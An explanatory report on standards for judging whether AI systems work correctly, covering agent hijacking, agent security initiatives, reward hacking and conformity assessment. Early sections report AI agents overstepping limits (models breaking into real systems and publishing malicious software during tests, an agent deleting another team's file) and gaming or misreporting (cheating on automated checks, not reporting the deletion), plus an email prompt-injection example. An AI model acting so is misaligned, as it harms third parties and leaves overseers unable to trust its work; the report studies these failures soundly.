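The case for new standards is that agents can fail in ways that are hard to find by examining either the model or the application alone. For example, an agent that manages someone's email might open a message with hidden instructions to forward private files. The model follows instructions well and the email program works as designed, but together they leak the files. Researchers call this *agent hijacking*. To study it, CAISI built a replica of an office software suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It also built a system that keeps improving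 its attacks, and found that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models withstand attackers who adapt.

NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* launched a programme in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. One project is about how a computer system can identify the agent contacting it, the person the agent is acting for, and what that person has authorised it to do. NIST received more than 600 emails about its concept paper, and respondents wanted it to build on existing protocols. A separate request for information on agent security drew about 400 submissions.

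Authorisation is a useful addition to the terms used to define correct operation, because none of the ISO/IEC definitions of accuracy, reliability or robustness depends on whether a system had permission to do what it did. The chest-scan tool only sorts a list, so it could hardly exceed its authority, but an agent with access to a company's files easily can. The initiative helps less with the older problem of deciding whether a system has done its task properly, since its three parts concern protocols, security and identity, and leadership in standards.

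### Agents that kept going

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that involved both authority and safety. Four of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests, in seven runs of about 10 to 34 hours of active work each. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

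In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. Researchers then reran parts of the incident with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls the two underlying problems biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no attempt by the model to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task.

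Several definitions of correct operation lead to the wrong conclusion here. Mythos 5 should have stopped when its circumstances changed drastically. Instead, it kept pursuing its task, which looks like robustness in the ISO/IEC sense. It also worked for hours without breaking down, which looks like reliability. NIST's explanation of robustness fits better because it includes limiting harm to people.

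The incidents provide some evidence for each of the three approaches. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, which supports assessing the whole system. But the models also behaved differently in ways that a model-level test could measure. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models' output correctly identified the scenario as a simulation each time, so their rates in real settings could be quite different.

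The evidence for agent standards comes from Claude Opus 4.7, which identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. The instructions did not specify which systems were in scope. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A standard requiring testers to state an agent's permissions might therefore have helped with Opus 4.7, though probably not with Mythos 5.

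Anthropic's pre-release audits had not indicated misbehaviour this serious. A company's assessment of its own models also needs to be checked by outsiders, and METR, an independent research organisation, has agreed to investigate the incidents.

### When an agent passes the test but not the task

Developers often use automatic checks to decide whether an agent has finished its work. An agent can pass these checks without doing the work, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and publishes the average rate for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that testers repeat each variant five times.

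The rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Smaller differences may be due to chance. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in a storage area that several teams share. An agent given this task deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Whether the agent worked correctly depends on which definition is used.

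| Definition | Verdict on the deleted file |
|---|---|
| Functional correctness (ISO/IEC) | Correct if the requirement was only to free up space |
| Reliability (ISO/IEC TS 5723) | Reliable if the agent frees up space every time |
| Performance (EU AI Act) | Depends on how the provider worded the intended purpose |
| Safety (Guide 51) | Unsafe if the lost file counts as damage to property and the risk was not tolerable |
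| Reward hacking (Gray Swan) | Cheating |

A developer could fix the requirement by adding "without deleting files in use", but another agent might delete the backups. This is another example of the oracle problem, because nobody can list every shortcut in advance.

Cheating also distorts the benchmarks that buyers use to compare models. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed at least one task by cheating.

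Kouremetis contrasts these results with an earlier NIST audit that found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from another set of security tests. Part of the gap is because the newer study's 37.1% is the share of passes that were cheated, while NIST's figure is a share of all logs. Cheated passes made up about 15% of all runs in the newer study, which is the fairer comparison. That rate is still about 50 times NIST's, though NIST was analysing older data collected for other purposes.

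Definitions of cheating vary too. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts any action outside a task's scope or against its explicit rules as cheating. NIST includes cases in which an agent uses information it would not have in the real setting the test imitates, even if no rule forbids it. Both use automated reviewers that can miss cases, so their figures for cheating are probably too low.

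An agent's record when working alone may also be a poor guide to how it works in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, although such agents rarely did so alone. Labelling the cheat as rejected did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Reliability calculations that multiply the failure rates of individual agents assume that agents fail independently, which was far from true in these experiments.

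### Benchmark scores and real work

Even an honest pass on a test may be weak evidence that a model is useful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives reasons to expect a gap between benchmark scores and usefulness. Benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them.

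In the November round, none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compares the two models at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the real tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, but an employer relying on the index would have seen no reason to prefer either because their index scores are roughly tied.

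These percentages measure how much of a grading scheme the work satisfied, not how many tasks the model finished. A report that satisfies 82% of the scheme might need an hour of editing, or it might contain one error that makes it worthless. Epoch is also a single employer with unusual work, so a law firm could get a different ranking. That supports assessing the application, since the study amounts to validation for one specific use. Keeping such results current would be laborious, because people had to grade the work by hand and developers release new models every few months.

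### What would settle which approach works

Independent teams could start by examining 100 serious failures of general-purpose models and agents and judging whether an assessment of the application, a test of the model or a rule about the agent's permissions would have prevented each one. If application assessments would have prevented nearly all of them, the duties on models would add little. The Anthropic incidents suggest a more mixed result, but four cases from one company's security tests are too few to generalise from.

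An experiment could test the information problem in recruitment. Ten firms might build hiring systems on the same model, with five of them receiving full test results and training details from its developer. Auditors would count the faults each firm missed. If the five firms without this information missed no more faults than the others, regulators could check the finished systems and not the model. If they all missed the same serious fault, regulators should look for it at the developer.

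Model-level scores need a different check. Researchers could test whether the cheating rates that Gray Swan publishes predict how often the same models cheat in companies' own software over the following year. A strong relationship would justify using a model's score in many applications. If the tools, permissions and teammates mattered more than the model, as Vaid's results suggest they might, the score would be of limited use to a buyer. Standards bodies should then focus on testing complete groups of agents with the access they will have when deployed.

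## What conformity assessment and certification attest

A hospital that can't test an AI tool that analyses scans may look for a certificate instead. Assessors disagree about what they should examine before issuing one. Some would run the tool on new scans and count the urgent cases it misses, while others would check how the company collects data, tests new versions and handles complaints.

Testing the product answers the hospital's question more directly, because a careful company can still build a bad tool. But a product test covers one version, and a company that updates its tool every month would need twelve tests a year. An assessment of the company's process can cover versions that don't exist yet. It can also reveal problems that a test on stored scans can't, such as a failure to read hospitals' complaints.

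### Certificates for organisations and for products

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. The organisation must assess the risks of its systems and their impact on people, choose controls, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) describes these requirements as process-oriented and notes that they include no procedures for verifying compliance with the Act.

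Suppose the scan tool's vendor requires a manager to sign a robustness report before any version goes on sale. An auditor picks ten releases and finds a signed report for each. One report gives a sensitivity of 60% on older scanners, and the manager signed it because the company's own minimum was 55%. The auditor can ask why the company chose 55% and whether that fits its policy, but ISO/IEC 42001 contains no figure to compare it with, so the company may well keep its certificate.

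A certificate also covers only its stated scope. A large company can get certification for the department that makes its chatbot and leave out the one that makes medical software.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, governs the bodies that issue these certificates. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, with requirements specific to AI, such as what auditors must know. Under the general standard, auditors return at least once a year and certificates run for three years. Certification bodies must also stop clients from putting the certification mark on a product, because buyers could think the product itself was certified.

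ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services. It has no technical requirements for AI; those come from a certification scheme, which specifies what the product must do, how to test it and whether anyone checks it again later. Someone who took no part in the evaluation makes the final certification decision. If a scheme required 85% sensitivity on three types of scanner, its certificate would be evidence of accuracy and robustness, at least for the version tested on those scanners. To a hospital, though, that certificate might look much the same as one from a scheme that required only a complete user manual.

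### The routes in the AI Act

Most of the high-risk uses in Annex III need no outside assessor. For points 2 to 8 of the annex, which include hiring, education and law enforcement, the law as reproduced by Springlex (2024) prescribes internal control, "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". A notified body is an independent assessor that a national authority has designated.

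Under the internal control procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, uses the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. The mark on a hiring tool is therefore the provider's own claim that the tool complies, although an authority can challenge it later.

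Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, however, providers of the biometric systems in point 1 can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, which examines the quality management system and technical documentation. This choice is open only to providers that have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. No harmonised standard yet covers accuracy or robustness, so if the duties applied today, the provider of a face recognition system would probably need a notified body. For systems used by police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

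A notified body can demand further tests, and if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. Assessment by a notified body is therefore the route most likely to include an independent check of how the system behaves. The chest-scan tool would follow the procedure for medical devices, which usually involves a notified body too.

| Route | What the assessor examines | What the result leaves open |
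|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation's policies, risk assessments, controls and internal audits | How accurate, robust or safe any particular system is |
| Product certificate under ISO/IEC 17065 | One product, against the requirements of a scheme | Any property or condition the scheme omits, and often later versions |
| AI Act, internal control | The provider's own quality system, documentation and development process | Whether anyone independent would agree that accuracy and robustness are "appropriate" |
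| AI Act, notified body | The quality system and technical documentation, with tests if needed | How the system will perform at a site unlike those in the evidence |
| Assessment against EN 18286 | The provider's quality management system | Whether a particular system meets Article 15 |

### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286 is the European standard for the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The Commission has since cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. A provider that follows the standard therefore gains a presumption of conformity for its quality management system, but this presumption does not extend to the accuracy of its products.

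CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft released for public comment, uses "quality" to mean only compliance with the AI Act. A note contrasts this with ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, which also covers customer expectations. If radiologists hate the scan tool's screen layout but the layout breaks no rule, the tool has no quality problem in this sense.

The draft requires a provider to document the quality management system common to all its AI systems, "not specific to a particular AI system". A company with a scan tool and a nurse-scheduling tool would describe one set of procedures for both. The company also sets its own measurable quality objectives. If one objective were to retest every tool within 60 days of a new scanner coming on the market, the company could meet it even with a tool that failed every retest.

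An audit against the standard can still lead to evidence about the product. The draft lists accuracy and robustness among the legal requirements that a provider must plan to meet. The provider can use cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards or its own technical solutions. If it uses either of the last two, it must justify its measures and document "objective evidence" that the system meets each requirement. With no cited standard for accuracy, the scan tool's provider would have to do this. An auditor can then ask for the test results, although the standard sets no minimum sensitivity to judge them by.

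The draft also defines validation as verification in which the specified requirements "are adequate for an intended purpose". A provider that calls its tool validated must therefore be able to justify why the minimum sensitivity it chose is adequate for the tool's intended purpose.

The standard changes a good deal for a provider that had no settled way to comply with Article 17, but a hospital comparing two scan tools will learn much less from it. CEN-CENELEC's announcement that the standard "changes everything" therefore overstates its effect.

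### Arguing from evidence to a claim

Assurance cases combine product tests and process audits. The developer starts with a *claim* specific enough to be false, such as "the shuttle's network recognises pedestrians in light rain". An *argument* then breaks the claim into smaller ones and explains why they would together establish it. Each smaller claim needs *evidence*, such as a test result, a calculation or an audit record. Finally, the developer looks for *defeaters*, which are reasons the claim might be false despite the evidence. The developer can rebut a defeater with more evidence, narrow the claim, or record the defeater as a remaining risk.

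Researchers at the University of York turned this into a method for learned components, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), in 2021. It has six stages, each of which produces one part of the argument. Engineers set the scope of the case, derive safety requirements for the model, and then justify the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. During verification, they use data that the development team has not seen, so that developers can't tune the model to the final test, even by accident. AMLAS starts from safety requirements for the whole system, so even a flawless AMLAS case could miss a hazard that the system's hazard analysis missed.

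UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, covers the whole vehicle. It requires a safety case but doesn't set a pass mark for safety. It lists many topics and pitfalls that the case has to address, which helps with hazards the developer didn't think of. It also requires an independent assessment, and indicators that show after release whether the case's assumptions still hold.

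Aviation engineers traditionally trace requirements into code, which doesn't work for a learned model. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance (second issue, 2024) replaces part of that trace with *learning assurance*, which means planned, systematic steps that give enough confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model will generalise and be robust. Developers define the operating conditions, check that the data represent them, and control and record the training. They then verify the model once after training and again after converting it to run on the aircraft's hardware, where different rounding can change its outputs.

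### A short case for the shuttle in rain

The driverless shuttle from the hospital campus travels at 8 metres per second and has to recognise a person at least 14 metres away to stop in time. Suppose its developer claims that, in rain of up to 5 millimetres an hour, the network recognises a person in the shuttle's path at that distance in more than 99% of encounters. The figures are again invented.

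| Smaller claim | Evidence | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 14 metres is enough | A braking calculation | The calculation assumes a dry road |
| The tests represent rainy days on campus | 30 volunteers each cross ten times under sprinklers | Nobody carried an umbrella, and sprinklers may not look like rain to a camera |
| The network misses fewer than 1% of people | No misses in 300 crossings | The crossings are not independent, because each volunteer crossed ten times |
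| The shuttle runs the network that was tested | Matching version numbers | Engineers compressed the network to fit the shuttle's computer |

Even 300 independent crossings without a miss would only just support the claim, so the evidence from 30 volunteers is too weak.

The braking calculation is the most serious weakness, and no test of the network could expose it. If a wet road reduces the shuttle's deceleration from 4 to 3 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs about 10.7 metres to brake instead of 8. The network then has to recognise people at about 16.7 metres, and nobody has checked whether it can. The developer could retrain the network and repeat the tests, but limiting the shuttle to 7 metres per second in rain would be cheaper. That limit brings the required distance back below 14 metres, so the existing evidence about the network becomes relevant again.

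Laying out the case this way lets an assessor challenge it one line at a time. But the people who write it usually want the product approved, so they may look harder for evidence that it is safe than for reasons to doubt it. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found it full of errors. He concluded that the work had been undermined from the start by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

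### From a legal phrase to an audit record

Buscemi and colleagues try to connect the AI Act's wording to checks that an assessor can carry out. They divide the duties for high-risk systems into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 verification activities. Only 13 of these activities are *tests* of how a system behaves. The other 53 are *controls*, such as keeping records and assigning responsibilities.

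An assessor would personally test even less of the system than that number suggests. For attacks, the activity is to "examine whether adversarial testing is conducted", which an assessor could do by reading someone else's report.

Seven of the activities, five tests and two controls, belong to the requirement based on Article 15. An assessor following up a change of scanner would go from "technical robustness and safety" to "resilience and reliability" and then to "drift detection", which means confirming that somebody monitors changes in the data and evaluates how the system behaves under them. The only activity under accuracy is a check of *calibration*, which is how well a tool's confidence scores match its actual performance. Calibration is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy, because if 1% of scans are urgent, a tool that gives every scan a 1% chance of being urgent is perfectly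 calibrated but can't tell urgent scans from the rest. The mapping does include performance metrics under technical documentation, and Buscemi and colleagues present it as a reference for others to extend.

The mapping sets no numerical thresholds. A provider that wanted a complete trail for the scan tool would have to add several steps, illustrated here with invented figures.

| Step | Entry for the scan tool | Judgement needed? |
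|---|---|---|
| Legal phrase | An "appropriate level" of robustness | Yes: whether Article 15 covers a new type of scanner |
| Definition | Maintaining functional correctness when the scanner changes | Yes: the Act doesn't define robustness |
| Metric | Sensitivity on each of three scanner types | Yes: this ignores false alarms |
| Threshold | 85% on each type | Yes: the number, and whether the measured rate or the lower end of its interval must reach it |
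| Test | 400 urgent scans per type, from hospitals that supplied no training data | Yes: which hospitals, and whose labels |
| Result | 360, 356 and 348 scans detected | No: this is counting |
| Audit record | Model version, scans, labels, results and signature | Partly: anyone can see whether the record is complete, but not whether it justifies the claim |

On the third type of scanner, the measured sensitivity is 87%, but the 95% confidence interval starts at about 83%, so the system passes if the measured value has to reach 85% and fails if the lower bound does. An auditor who finds only the word "pass" in the file can't tell which rule the provider used, or whether the provider chose it after seeing the result. A dated record of the rule would show both.

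Most of the judgement therefore comes before the test, and certificates usually include the least detail about that stage. A full record of the choices made doesn't remove the judgement, but it lets an authority object to one choice, such as which hospitals supplied the scans, without having to prove that the whole assessment was wrong.

Buscemi and colleagues applied their mapping to a real system that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal networks, made by the Swedish truck manufacturer Scania. The results include six of the seven activities for Article 15. Four entries describe something the developers had done or built, such as tests with simulated attacks. The other two are instructions, including one to "ensure" that the system has a fallback mode. The case study gives no detection rates, and the mapping deliberately leaves out sector standards such as ISO 26262, which are very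 important for trucks. The case study shows that the mapping can organise evidence about a real product, but it didn't test whether an assessor using the mapping would catch a bad one.

### Whether assessments catch bad systems

There is very little direct evidence on whether conformity assessment or certification reduces AI incidents or makes AI products more reliable. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so nobody can compare the incident records of assessed and unassessed systems. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are too new to have much of a record, and no public study seems to have tested whether certified companies make more reliable products.

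In one pilot in 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. The pilot produced practical lessons about choosing tests and finding suitable data, but it wasn't designed to check whether two testers would reach the same verdict on the same system.

A New York City law requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. The city's enforcement agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. Auditors from the state comptroller's office reviewed the same companies and reported in December 2025 that they had found at least 17 potential cases. This suggests that assessors might not agree even when the requirements are fairly concrete. They have much more room to disagree when they have to decide whether a sensitivity of 70% is "appropriate".

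Approval has not prevented all faults in medical devices either, since some FDA-authorised AI devices have been recalled. The recalls alone don't show how well the FDA's reviews work, because nobody knows how many faulty devices the reviews kept off the market.

A well-known failure of process assessment comes from medical devices. The French company PIP made breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved material. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had assessed PIP's quality system and visited regularly, but PIP hid the industrial silicone before announced inspections. Years of checking procedures missed the fraud, though opening a few implants would have exposed it. French inspectors uncovered it in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the medical device rules of the time did not generally require a notified body to test devices or make unannounced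 visits unless it had evidence of a problem.

The strongest experimental evidence on how auditors' incentives affect their reports comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly selected some factories for a system in which auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a common fund and knew that others might repeat their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories cut their pollution. AI certification differs in many ways, but there too the company seeking the certificate usually chooses and pays the assessor.

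### Testing the assessors

The PIP case supports examining products, since a company that lies in its records can pass any audit that relies on them. The argument for examining processes is strongest after release. If a hospital reports that the scan tool misses collapsed lungs on a new portable scanner, a working complaints procedure might make the company act, which a product certificate from last spring won't do.

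On present evidence, any certificate that mentions accuracy or robustness should rest on an independent test of the product and state the version tested, the conditions and the result. A process audit is better for checking what the company does between tests. Drawing on the FDA's change control plans, an assessor could combine the two by testing the first version, approving the rules for later ones, and retesting a few updates chosen at random.

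An experiment with planted faults could show how much process audits and product tests each add. Researchers could give 20 certification bodies the same budget to assess the same cooperative company, with ten auditing its process and ten testing its product. The company's scan tool would fail on portable scanners, and its complaints department would close every report unread. If the product testers caught only the scanner fault and the auditors caught only the complaints fault, buyers would need both kinds of assessment. If the auditors found both, the extra cost of product testing would be harder to justify. Comparing results within each group would also provide the missing evidence on whether assessors agree.

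Finding out whether certification reduces harm would take longer. Regulators could publish every certificate and link it to later incident reports, but simply comparing certified products with uncertified ones would mislead because careful companies are more likely to seek certificates. Regulators could avoid this problem by using random assignment, as the Gujarat experiment did. If there are too few notified bodies to assess every provider at once, an authority could choose at random which providers go first and compare their products' incidents with those of the providers still waiting.
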